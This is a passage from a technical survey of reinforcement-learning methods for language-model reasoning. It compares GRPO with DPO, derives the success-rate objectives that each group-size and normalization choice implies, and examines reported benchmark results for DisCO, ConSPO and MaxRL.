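
Contrast helps for the simpler reason that subtracting the incorrect answers' mean gradient makes the signal larger. The equation gives $\mu_+-\mu_-=\mu_+/(1-p)$, so the signal doubles at $p=0.5$. If every answer's gradient is equally noisy, an evenly split group of eight has twice the ratio of squared signal to variance that its four correct answers would have alone, because the squared signal quadruples while the variance only doubles. A baseline has the same benefit in ordinary REINFORCE, where it lets failed answers contribute to the update.

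### Are two answers enough?

If contrast between answers is what matters, two answers per question should be enough. Wu and colleagues argue that small groups need not make the gradient noisier, which is the usual concern, because noise depends on the number of answers in the whole batch. A trainer can therefore use smaller groups and more questions. They compare 256 questions with two answers each to 32 questions with sixteen each, for 512 answers in both cases.

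Group size also matters, even when the total number of answers is fixed. With mean-centring in its leave-one-out form, the average squared weight on an answer is $p(1-p)\,G/(G-1)$. That is $2p(1-p)$ for pairs and about $1.07\,p(1-p)$ for groups of sixteen. The figure is higher for pairs because a single other answer gives a poor estimate of the success rate. On Choi and colleagues' assumptions about noise, pairs therefore give nearly twice the variance of groups of sixteen for the same number of answers. The extra questions offset some of this, since a batch of 256 questions represents the training set better than a batch of 32.

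Another worry is that two attempts will rarely solve a hard question. Wu and colleagues answer that the chance of solving it depends on the total number of attempts during training. If $p=0.05$, sixteen attempts include at least one success 56% of the time, whether the model makes them all at once or in eight separate pairs. If the model improves between pairs, the chance is higher. Their proof is about successes rather than mixed groups, and a pair with two successes gives no signal, but this hardly matters on hard questions. At $p=0.05$, eight pairs include at least one mixed pair 55% of the time.

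### Where DPO's loss comes from

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal of earlier preference-based training, which is to earn a high reward $r$ without moving far from a reference model:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(q,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This problem has a known solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

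$$\pi^*(y\mid q)=\frac{1}{Z(q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)\,e^{r(q,y)/\beta}$$

Computing the rescaling constant $Z(q)$ would mean summing over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(q,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)}+\beta\log Z(q)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two answers' rewards. Since $Z(q)$ is the same for both answers, it cancels. What remains for each answer is an *implicit reward*, which compares the model in training with the reference model:

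$$\hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)}$$

DPO chooses the parameters that make the observed preferences most probable. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_+)-\hat r(y_-)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, not a standard deviation.

### One pair under both methods

Reducing DPO's loss moves the parameters, for each pair, along

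$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_-)-\hat r(y_+)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_+\mid q)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_-\mid q)\big]$$

For a pair with one correct and one incorrect answer, 2-GRPO with one update per batch moves them along

$$\tfrac12\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_+\mid q)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_-\mid q)\big]$$

if one leaves out length normalization and the KL penalty. The brackets are identical in form. At the start of DPO training the factors in front match too, up to the constant $\beta$. The model then equals its reference, both implicit rewards are zero, and $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$.

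After that the factors differ. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 10. (For answers of 500 tokens, that is a change of only 0.02 per token.) The implicit rewards now differ by 2, and the logistic factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. Equal changes in the wrong direction would have raised it to 0.88. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. 2-GRPO gives every right–wrong pair a factor of ½, however far apart the model's probabilities for the two answers are. In larger groups the factor depends on how many answers were correct, but not on those probabilities.

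| | DPO | 2-GRPO with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the ordering | A person picks the better answer | A checker grades each answer separately |
| Source of the answers | Usually a stored dataset | The current model, at every step |
| Ties | None, because the labeller has to choose | No update |
| Reference model | Inside the loss, where it helps set the weight | Only in an optional penalty |
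| Weight on a pair | Shrinks as the model separates the pair | ½ for every right–wrong pair |
| Answer length | Sums over tokens | Averages over tokens in the original GRPO |

GRPO can probably use a constant weight because it trains on fresh samples. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight from DPO can make the model degenerate, even though DPO's update then has the same form as 2-GRPO's. In a stored dataset, the same rejected answer keeps appearing however improbable it has become, so a constant weight would keep lowering its probability. GRPO stops doing this once the model no longer generates such answers.

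In 2-GRPO, the signal weakens as right–wrong pairs become rarer. They make up 50% of pairs when the model's success rate on the question is $p=0.5$, 18% at $p=0.9$ and 2% at $p=0.99$. The signal therefore depends on the success rate, whereas DPO's weight depends on two particular answers. Clipping can also stop a token's update, but it depends on how far the token's probability has moved since sampling, not on the distance between the two answers.

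Human labels and stored answers are the usual way of running DPO, but its loss does not require them. A trainer can let a checker label the model's own fresh answers and apply DPO's loss to those pairs. A method called TRPA does this. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, put it in a common form with GRPO:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\omega(q)\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(s(o_+)-s(o_-)\big)\big]\Big]$$

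Here $\omega$ is the question's weight, $s$ is a score that rises with an answer's probability, and the inner average runs over pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. GRPO uses $\ell(z)=z$, while TRPA uses $\ell(z)=\log\sigma(\beta z)$, as DPO does. The slope of $\ell$ determines each pair's weight. This slope is constant for GRPO but falls as $z$ increases for TRPA.

Li and colleagues also trained models with both methods and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TRPA averaged 47.0% and GRPO 45.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, TRPA averaged 57.8% and GRPO 59.2%. These results give no sign that the shape of DPO's loss is consistently better or worse, but they don't isolate its effect, because the methods also differ in their question weights and KL penalties.

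In a blog post replying to Wu and colleagues, Fireworks AI makes the converse claim that DPO can be as powerful as reinforcement learning if one repeats it on answers from a recent version of the model. Fireworks sells model training and hosting, so its claim deserves some caution, but it fits the idea that fresh answers account for much of the practical difference between the two methods.

### How much does "contrastive" cover?

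Wu and colleagues' definition requires only that the loss raise the likelihood of positive examples and lower that of negative ones. RLOO meets this definition, as does REINFORCE with any fixed baseline between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues show that Dr. GRPO, which omits the standard-deviation division, also meets it, so that division cannot be what makes GRPO contrastive.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) extends the rewriting from right-or-wrong rewards to graded ones. GRPO's objective on a question then equals half the average absolute advantage times the difference between two weighted average scores, one for answers with positive advantages and one for answers with negative advantages. Each answer is weighted by the size of its advantage. The algebra requires only that advantages average to zero, which is true of any policy-gradient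 method whose baseline is the expected reward. Another paper, *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, calls both DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback contrastive. Because the term covers nearly every method in the field, it is weak evidence that any two of them are the same.

Mroueh's own formula shows how little the label rules out. Without clipping or the KL penalty, the objective for one question is the weight on successes times the new success rate $p'$, minus the weight on failures times the new failure rate. If the old success rate was 0.1, this is

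$$3p'-\tfrac13(1-p')\approx3.33\,p'-0.33$$

The "contrastive loss" is a straight line in the success rate, so within one such step, improving it and making a correct answer more likely are the same thing. (Mroueh uses this form to work out where repeated steps lead.)

2-GRPO, the version of GRPO that most resembles DPO, is also the closest to a plain policy gradient. A correct answer gets an advantage of +1 if its partner is wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is the true success rate on the question, and zero otherwise. Its average advantage is therefore $1-p$, and an incorrect answer's is $-p$, as Wu and colleagues prove. REINFORCE gives the same weights when its baseline is $p$, so on average 2-GRPO follows the gradient of the success rate. Wu and colleagues note that the advantages differ from those of large-group GRPO only by a scaling factor, which they regard as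 a design choice. That factor is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so it varies from question to question.

DPO also assumes a model of how a gap in quality turns into a label. GRPO has no such model, and its objective isn't the likelihood of any data. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B nine times out of ten. DPO's loss on that pair is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by $\log 9\approx2.2$, so the amount of disagreement among labellers determines how far DPO separates the answers. A deterministic checker always gives the same label for a pair, so with its labels DPO's loss would keep falling as the gap in implicit rewards widened and would never reach a minimum.

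GRPO and DPO move the model in the same direction on a single pair. Over a whole batch they agree only partly, because they weight the pairs differently and the sums can point in different directions. The phrase "Your GRPO is secretly DPO" goes further than the result of Wu and colleagues, who establish a common gradient form for right-or-wrong rewards and leave continuous rewards to later work.

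### Training on the comparison directly

The comparison reading may still be useful for finding new methods. Li and colleagues connect GRPO to a standard measure of classifiers, the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Here the examples are correct and incorrect answers to one question, and the score measures how probable the model finds an answer. A yes-or-no comparison of scores has no useful gradient, so methods that maximize AUC replace it with a smooth function of the gap between the scores. GRPO in effect uses the gap itself.

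Li and colleagues build their method, DisCO (Discriminative Constrained Optimization), on this connection. The basic version also uses the plain gap but removes GRPO's weight on each question. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, or by its average probability ratio without clipping. To keep updates small, it adds a penalty that is zero until the KL divergence between the old and new models exceeds $10^{-4}$, then grows with the square of the excess.

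The full version addresses a weakness of AUC. In Li and colleagues' example, one correct answer scores 0.5, one incorrect answer scores 0.9, and 99 other incorrect answers score 0.001. The AUC is an excellent 0.99, yet the model still favours a wrong answer. DisCO therefore emphasizes the highest-scoring incorrect answers by maximizing

$$-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{o_-}\left[\exp\left(\frac{s(o_-)-s(o_+)}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

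averaged over correct answers. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strong the emphasis is. In the example, the top wrong answer would get 99% of the downward weight at $\tau=0.1$ but only 2.4% at $\tau=1$, when an equal share would be 1%.

Li and colleagues trained two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, sampling eight answers per question. Across six mathematics benchmarks, DisCO with log-probability scores averaged 53.3% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 45.7% for GRPO and 47.3% for DAPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, DisCO scored 62.5% and GRPO 59.2%. Li and colleagues left out DAPO's dynamic sampling so that the methods would use equal compute for generation.

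Most of these gains seem more likely to have come from removing the question weights and the clipping than from the finer comparison. The basic version contrasts right and wrong answers in the same linear way as GRPO, and it already beat the other methods that Li and colleagues trained. When they put clipping back into it, the model's outputs lost their variety and its performance fell. The emphasis on high-scoring wrong answers must also have been slight. For log-probability scores they set $\tau=10$, so a wrong answer whose average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than another's, which is a large gap, gets only 5% more weight. With probability ratios the scores all start at 1, so the first update on each batch weights all wrong answers equally.

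### Credit that depends on the gap

In GRPO every correct answer in a group gets the same credit, whether the model already finds it far more probable than the wrong answers or far less. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* treats this as a flaw and proposes ConSPO (Contrastive Sequence-level Policy Optimization) to correct it. ConSPO scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, $s$. For each correct answer $i$ it then computes

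$$P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{e^{s_i/\tau}+\sum_{j\ \text{incorrect}}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

and maximizes the average of $\tau\log P_i$. This is an InfoNCE loss, a standard objective in contrastive learning, which rewards a model for picking one positive example out of a set of negatives.

In ConSPO, the credit for a correct answer is proportional to $1-P_i$, so it shrinks as the answer's score rises above those of the wrong answers. Most of the downward push goes to the highest-scoring wrong answers. With one correct and one incorrect answer, the objective becomes $\tau\log\sigma\big((s_+-s_-)/\tau\big)$, which has the same form as DPO's loss but no reference model. ConSPO therefore shows roughly what GRPO would look like if it used DPO's loss.

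The second criticism behind ConSPO is that GRPO scores answers by clipped probability ratios instead of the probabilities from which the model generates text. This difference matters only when a trainer takes several gradient steps per batch, because on the first step every ratio is 1 and its gradient equals the gradient of the token's log-probability.

ConSPO beat GRPO on average with all five base models. These are the average scores, in percent, on seven mathematics benchmarks (four for the Llama 3B model):

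| Base model | GRPO | DisCO | ConSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.1 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.1 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 30.3 | 31.7 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.4 | 28.6 | 29.2 |

The table is also an outside check on DisCO. Li and colleagues reported that DisCO beat GRPO by 7.6 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 with the 7-billion-parameter one. Here, with the same two models and the same training dataset, it leads by 1.7 and 0.3 points. The benchmarks differ slightly, but both sets include AIME 2024, where DisCO's lead with the smaller model went from 12.7 points to a deficit of 0.3. A method's results evidently depend a lot on who tunes it and its rivals, and the same caution applies to ConSPO's own lead.

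Replacing the InfoNCE objective with GRPO's linear difference lowered ConSPO's average for the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 42.7%, the largest drop from any single change. The paper takes this as evidence that credit should depend on the score gaps. But ConSPO, like DisCO, uses a temperature of 10, at which the credit hardly varies. In a group with two correct and six incorrect answers, $1-P_i$ is 0.857 if all the scores are equal and 0.851 if a correct answer leads the wrong ones by 0.5 per token. At $\tau=0.1$ the latter would fall to 0.039, but the paper reports that very low temperatures make training less stable.

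ConSPO also subtracts a small margin from each correct answer's score, so that training keeps widening the gap after the correct answer scores slightly higher. The margin rises from zero to 0.01 over the first 30% of training. In the same group, with equal scores, the full margin raises $1-P_i$ from 0.8571 to 0.8573. Removing the margin lowered the average benchmark score by 0.3 points, and holding it fixed lowered the score by 0.5. Such small changes in the training signal are unlikely to have these effects, so differences of half a point may well be due to chance.

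ConSPO makes a larger change to how much it weights each question. When scores are nearly equal, the total upward weight in a group with $m$ incorrect answers is about $m/(m+1)$. In a group of eight, that is 0.875 with one correct answer, 0.8 with four and 0.5 with seven. GRPO's corresponding weights are 0.331, 0.5 and 0.331. ConSPO therefore puts relatively more weight on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If the linear version in the ablation kept GRPO's question weights, the 1.7-point drop could come mostly from the change in those weights rather than from the finer comparison of answers.

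## Is GRPO still maximizing the chance of a correct answer?

Davis and Recht (2025) argue in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that GRPO still aims for a higher success rate, even though it works by comparing answers. They show that with right-or-wrong rewards, its average update on a question is the gradient of $h(p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate and $h$ is an increasing function. Over a whole training set, the objective is the average of $h(p)$ across questions. The objectives of plain REINFORCE and methods that train only on correct answers differ from GRPO's only in the shape of $h$.

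### Conditioning on the other answers

The proof requires that an answer's weight depend only on whether it is correct and how many of the other answers are correct. GRPO's advantages meet this condition. Let $m$ be the number of correct answers among the other $G-1$. Let $b_m$ be the weight an answer gets if it is correct and $a_m$ the weight it gets if it is incorrect. In a group of eight with $m=1$, a correct answer would bring the number of correct answers to two and get $b_1 \approx +1.73$, while an incorrect one would leave that number at one and get $a_1 \approx -0.38$.

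First hold $m$ fixed. The model generates its answers independently, so the value of $m$ carries no information about the remaining answer. The average contribution of that answer is

$$b_m\sum_{o\ \text{correct}}\pi_\theta(o)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o)+a_m\sum_{o\ \text{incorrect}}\pi_\theta(o)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o)=b_m\nabla p+a_m\nabla(1-p)=(b_m-a_m)\nabla p$$

Because $\pi\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, each sum is the gradient of a total probability, which is $p$ for the correct answers and $1-p$ for the incorrect ones. So whatever $m$ is, the average update points along $\nabla p$, the direction in which the success rate rises fastest. With $m=1$ in a group of eight, the multiplier is $1.73+0.38=2.11$.

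The second step averages over $m$, which follows a binomial distribution with $G-1$ trials and success probability $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}[g]=h'(p)\,\nabla p,\qquad h'(p)=\sum_{m=0}^{G-1}(b_m-a_m)\binom{G-1}{m}p^m(1-p)^{G-1-m}$$

By the chain rule, $h'(p)\nabla p$ is the gradient of $h(p)$, so integrating $h'$ gives the objective. The objective rises with $p$ because a correct answer always gets a larger weight than an incorrect one would in its place.

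DPO's weights do not meet the condition because they depend on the model's probabilities for the two answers. This proof therefore does not show that DPO has an objective of the form $h(p)$.

### The objective behind each method

Plain REINFORCE has $b_m=1$ and $a_m=0$, so $h'(p)=1$ and $h(p)=p$, the success rate itself. For GRPO in large groups, the group's mean and standard deviation approach their true values, $p$ and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The gap between the weights on a correct and an incorrect answer then approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and integrating gives

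$$h(p)=2\arcsin\sqrt p$$

This function, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, equals 0.20 at $p=0.1$, 0.50 at $p=0.5$ and 0.80 at $p=0.9$. It is fairly close to a straight line but steeper near both ends.

Rejection sampling, a third family of methods, discards the wrong answers and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones. If a trainer samples $G$ answers and averages the gradients of the correct ones, Davis and Recht's formula gives $h'(p)=\big(1-(1-p)^G\big)/p$. This is close to $1/p$ unless correct answers are rare for the group size, so $h$ is close to $\log p$. If the trainer instead samples until it has a fixed number of correct answers, the objective is exactly $\log p$.

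All of these objectives can also come from mean-centred rewards, with a different divisor for each:

| Divide the centred rewards by | Objective $h(p)$ in large groups |
|---|---|
| Nothing (RLOO, Dr. GRPO) | $p$ |
| Standard deviation (GRPO) | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ |
| Mean | $\log p$ |
| Variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, found the arcsine objective independently and by a shorter route. They start from the update within one group, $\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. In large groups, $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the contrast between right and wrong answers, $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$, approaches $\nabla p/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. The product approaches $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. In this limit, the update that contrasts right and wrong answers is therefore also a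 gradient step that increases the success rate.

The result also provides a way to measure GRPO's progress, because the value of the arcsine function rises as the model improves. The value of $J$ does not measure progress because, as Thrampoulidis and colleagues explain, $J$ treats the model that generated the answers as fixed. The arcsine function is the objective for a sequence of updates that each use fresh answers.

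Statisticians have long applied this transform to sample proportions. If $k$ of $G$ independent attempts succeed, the variance of $\arcsin\sqrt{k/G}$ is about $1/(4G)$, almost regardless of the true success rate. GRPO's division thus puts questions on a scale where their estimated success rates are about equally noisy. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open whether this makes training more stable.

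### Groups of two, three and four

The arcsine is a large-group limit and can be inaccurate for common group sizes. Bay and Yearick calculate that with eight answers per group, GRPO's average update has 93% of its limiting size when $p=0.5$ but only 54% when $p=0.05$. Reaching 95% would take 11 answers at $p=0.5$ and 69 at $p=0.05$.

For very small groups the curve disappears altogether. The following cases are a calculation from Davis and Recht's formula, with the small constant that prevents division by zero set to zero. The gap in weights is then

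$$b_m-a_m=\sqrt{\frac{G-1-m}{m+1}}+\sqrt{\frac{m}{G-m}}$$

| Group size | Gap for $m=0,1,\dots,G-1$ | Slope $h'(p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.414, 1.414, 1.414 | 1.414 |
| 4 | 1.732, 1.577, 1.577, 1.732 | $1.732-0.464\,p(1-p)$ |

With two answers, $h(p)=p$ exactly. With three, $h(p)=\sqrt2\,p$, and the learning rate can absorb the constant factor. The function $h$ first becomes nonlinear with four answers, but only slightly, since its slope is 1.73 at $p=0$ and $p=1$ and 1.62 at $p=1/2$.

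With groups of two or three answers, dividing by the standard deviation leaves the objective of mean-centring unchanged apart from a constant factor, because every group with both correct and incorrect answers has the same standard deviation. It is 0.5 for a group of two and 0.471 for a group of three, whether one or two of the three answers are correct. A group of four can split one to three, with a standard deviation of 0.433, or two to two, with 0.5, so GRPO no longer divides all mixed groups by the same number.

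2-GRPO, the version that looks most like DPO, therefore has the simplest absolute objective of any version, as Wu and colleagues' result on its average advantages already implied. This makes it hard to argue that a pairwise update must have a pairwise goal.

These calculations include unanimous groups, which contribute zero. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves them out and again finds that GRPO's average update is the success-rate gradient times a factor that depends on $p$, but this factor is larger and varies differently with $p$. For pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the average update is $\nabla p/\big(2p(1-p)\big)$. Resampling each question until its two answers disagree would therefore change the objective from $p$ to half the log-odds, $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

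### Starting from the objective

Thrampoulidis and colleagues also run the argument in reverse. To maximize a chosen function $F(p)$, a trainer can give each answer the advantage

$$A_i=F'(\hat p)\,(r_i-\hat p),\qquad \hat p=k/G$$

This requires changing one line of existing GRPO code. In small groups, $\hat p$ is a noisy estimate, so the method only approximates the chosen objective.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues mainly study pass@K, the probability that at least one of $K$ independent answers is correct, or $1-(1-p)^K$. It matters when a user can check several attempts and keep one that works. Some researchers had trained for pass@K by differentiating it directly, while Chen and colleagues had altered GRPO's advantages. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, in large groups, the altered advantages maximize $\tfrac2K\arcsin\sqrt{\text{pass@}K}$. This is GRPO's usual transform, up to a constant,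 applied to pass@K instead of the chance that one attempt succeeds.

An objective with advantages of this form does not necessarily rise with the success rate. In one example, Thrampoulidis and colleagues add an uncertainty bonus, $-\lambda\big[p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)\big]$, to the arcsine objective. The bonus is largest at $p=0.5$. If $\lambda$ is a little above 1.5, the sum starts to fall around $p=0.9$, so on questions with about that success rate the update makes correct answers *less* probable. A still larger $\lambda$ moves the objective's maximum below $p=1$. Neither happens in ordinary GRPO, because its $h$ rises all the way to $p=1$.

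### The case for the logarithm

If GRPO maximizes a transformed success rate, a different transform might be better. Tajwar and colleagues (2026) argue for the logarithm in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. Supervised learning usually maximizes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, which the dataset supplies. When a checker grades the model's answers instead, the similar quantity is the probability of success. On this view, researchers maximize expected reward only because they cannot differentiate through the sampling and checking of answers.

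Tajwar and colleagues relate the two objectives through a series:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},\qquad \nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Here $k$ counts attempts, not correct answers. Plain reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Dropping the others matters little when $p$ is near 1 but a great deal when $p$ is near 0. Averaging the gradients of the correct answers in a group of $G$ gives an unbiased estimate of the first $G$ terms. More samples therefore move the objective closer to $\log p$, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

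The MaxRL method subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by that mean. In a group with two correct answers out of eight, it gives each correct answer an advantage of +3 and each incorrect one −1, while GRPO gives them +1.73 and −0.58.

Davis and Recht doubt that maximizing $\log p$ is maximum likelihood in the usual sense unless a question has a single correct answer. A mathematics problem has many correct solutions, and $\log p$ does not depend on how the model divides its probability among them. Tajwar and colleagues count all equivalent answers as one outcome, which makes $\log p$ a coherent likelihood, but for an imagined dataset in which every question comes with one observed success. The analogy with supervised learning is a reason to try the logarithm, but only experiments can justify adopting it.

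The experiments favour MaxRL. Tajwar and colleagues first trained an image classifier, where the log objective can be computed exactly. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched exact training, while REINFORCE made little progress from a low initial success rate. They then trained a 3-million-parameter model to find paths through mazes. MaxRL with four answers per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and with 16 answers it did better than GRPO with 128.

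MaxRL's gains on language tasks were mostly in pass@k. When training a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for 50 epochs, MaxRL improved more slowly than GRPO and RLOO at first but overtook them after about 30. On Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each tested on four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-attempt accuracy. In seven of the eight comparisons, it also improved pass@k over both the GRPO model and the starting model. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it used samples 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficiently as GRPO.

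### When does the transform matter?

Davis and Recht write that they "do not see a reason to prefer any h more than the identity". With only one question, every increasing $h$ gives an equivalent optimization problem. With many questions and a model flexible enough to solve them all, every increasing $h$ has the same optimum, a success rate of 1 on each question. They compare choosing $h$ to choosing between two standard classification losses, which lead to the same solution when a perfect classifier exists.

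Real training doesn't meet these conditions. A model may lack the capacity to solve every question, training stops before every success rate reaches 1, and all questions share one set of parameters, so improving on one can lower the success rate on another. The slope of $h$ then determines which trade-offs training favors.

Suppose a small change to the parameters raises the success rate on a hard question, with $p=0.05$, by 0.001 and lowers it on another question, with $p=0.5$, by 0.002. The effects on the objective, in thousandths, are:

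| Method | Hard question | Other question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, or GRPO with groups of two | +1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | +2.5 | −3.7 | −1.2 |
| GRPO in the large-group limit | +4.6 | −4.0 | +0.6 |
| Log objective | +20.0 | −4.0 | +16.0 |

The change lowers the average success rate, yet it counts as an improvement under the arcsine and the logarithm. GRPO with groups of eight sides with plain REINFORCE here, because its slope on hard questions is well short of the limit. (Only the sign of each total is comparable between rows, since the objectives use different scales.)

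Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) study such conflicts for pass@k in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. On any single question, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of the success rate $p$ multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which is never negative. This multiplier is larger for hard questions, whose gradients may point against the average gradient. Barakat and colleagues prove that when this effect is strong enough, a small step that raises pass@k lowers the average success rate. The same reasoning applies to any two increasing functions of $p$ whose slopes differ.

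*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a stronger result in a simplified model, where training only shifts probability among strategies that all questions share. Once the strategies have specialized, every update that raises the average success rate lowers the success rate on at least one question. This trade-off follows from the model's assumptions, so the theorem doesn't show how common it is in a real network.

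Training results suggest that the choice of method matters more when the model starts out weak. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on arithmetic puzzles, of which it initially solved 2.5%. Dividing centred rewards by their mean, as MaxRL does, raised this to about 80%, while GRPO and RLOO both levelled off at about 74%. The methods did not differ notably when training began with fine-tuned models that already solved 30% to 40% of their problems.

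GRPO's arcsine objective did not do noticeably better than RLOO's identity objective in either setting. This fits Davis and Recht's view that there is little reason to prefer one over the other. However, the puzzle result suggests that the logarithm performs differently from these two when a model starts with few successes.

The outcome also depends on more than the objective. Heckel and colleagues found that rejection sampling performed worse than dividing by the mean, even though both have the objective $\log p$. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) analyses a family of objectives with slope $p^{-\gamma}$, which includes the success rate at $\gamma=0$ and the logarithm at $\gamma=1$. A larger $\gamma$ tends to lengthen steps as well as shift them towards hard questions, so comparing values of $\gamma$ at a single learning rate can mix up the two effects. Zheng shows that after correcting for step length,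 the best $\gamma$ depends on the measure of success, on how readily each question's success rate responds to training, and on the noise in the updates.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem describes average updates and doesn't cover their noise, so comparing answers can make training more efficient without changing the objective.

Like the group-standard-deviation identity, the theorem assumes a single update on fresh answers. Thrampoulidis and colleagues treat their formula as only a proxy when the trainer reuses a batch. A KL penalty adds a gradient that pulls the model towards the reference, so the best policy may have $p<1$.

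Length normalization breaks one step of the proof because the sum over correct answers becomes $\sum\nabla\pi_\theta(o)/|o|$, which is not the gradient of $p$. The update can then favour short correct answers over long ones even when this doesn't raise the success rate.

The restriction to right-or-wrong rewards is the hardest to remove. With such rewards, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the success rate determines the whole distribution of rewards, so a function of that one number can describe the objective. If the checker makes mistakes, the number is the rate at which it accepts answers, whether or not they are correct. With graded rewards, two models can have the same average reward but very different spreads, and the spread affects GRPO's update because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Heckel and colleagues state that in this case no function of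 the expected reward has GRPO's update as its gradient.

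## When does comparing answers change which answers the model favours?

When an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, GRPO's average update raises the success rate, so comparing answers and averaging their rewards favour the same answers. The two can favour different answers when scores take more than two values, or when an answer's reward depends on the rest of its group. Even with right-or-wrong scores, dividing by the standard deviation affects how far the model can move under a KL penalty. Working out where training would stop is one way to study these effects.

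### Where GRPO comes to rest

Vojnovic and Yun look for GRPO's *stationary policies*. A policy is stationary if no other policy does better on the objective that GRPO builds from groups of answers generated by that policy. Training that reaches such a policy can stay there. Their analysis ignores clipping and assumes that answer probabilities can be set separately for each question, whereas a real network shares its parameters across questions.

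Let $\mathcal P_G(o\mid\pi)$ be the average advantage of answer $o$ when the other $G-1$ answers in its group come from policy $\pi$. The reward part of GRPO's objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathcal P_G(o\mid\pi_{\text{old}})\big]$$

An answer from the new policy is compared with answers from the old policy. With two answers per group, the advantage is the sign of the score difference, so $\mathcal P_2(o\mid\pi_{\text{old}})$ is the probability that $o$ scores higher than an answer from the old policy minus the probability that it scores lower.

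This is also the reward term of Nash learning from human feedback, where each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer, adjusted by KL penalties that keep both players near a reference model. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching policy, and because the game is symmetric, both end up with the same one. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) explains that, without the penalties, this policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. The preferences don't have to come from an underlying score.

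In GRPO with pairs, the frozen old policy is the opponent, and a stationary policy is a best response to itself. This matches Nash learning exactly if a tie counts as half a win for each side.

This aim can differ from maximizing a score when scores vary by chance. Suppose answer A scores 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability, B scores 0.1, 0.6 or 0.8, and C scores 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. All three average 0.5, but A beats B in five of the nine possible match-ups, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. Mean-centring favours none of the three on average, while normalizing in groups of two favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. The only policy that no other policy beats on average is then an equal mixture of the three.

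In very large groups the reward term becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[r]}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ is the standard deviation of the old policy's rewards. Now only average rewards decide which answers gain. The group size therefore determines whether GRPO counts wins or averages scores.

### Why right-or-wrong scores are a special case

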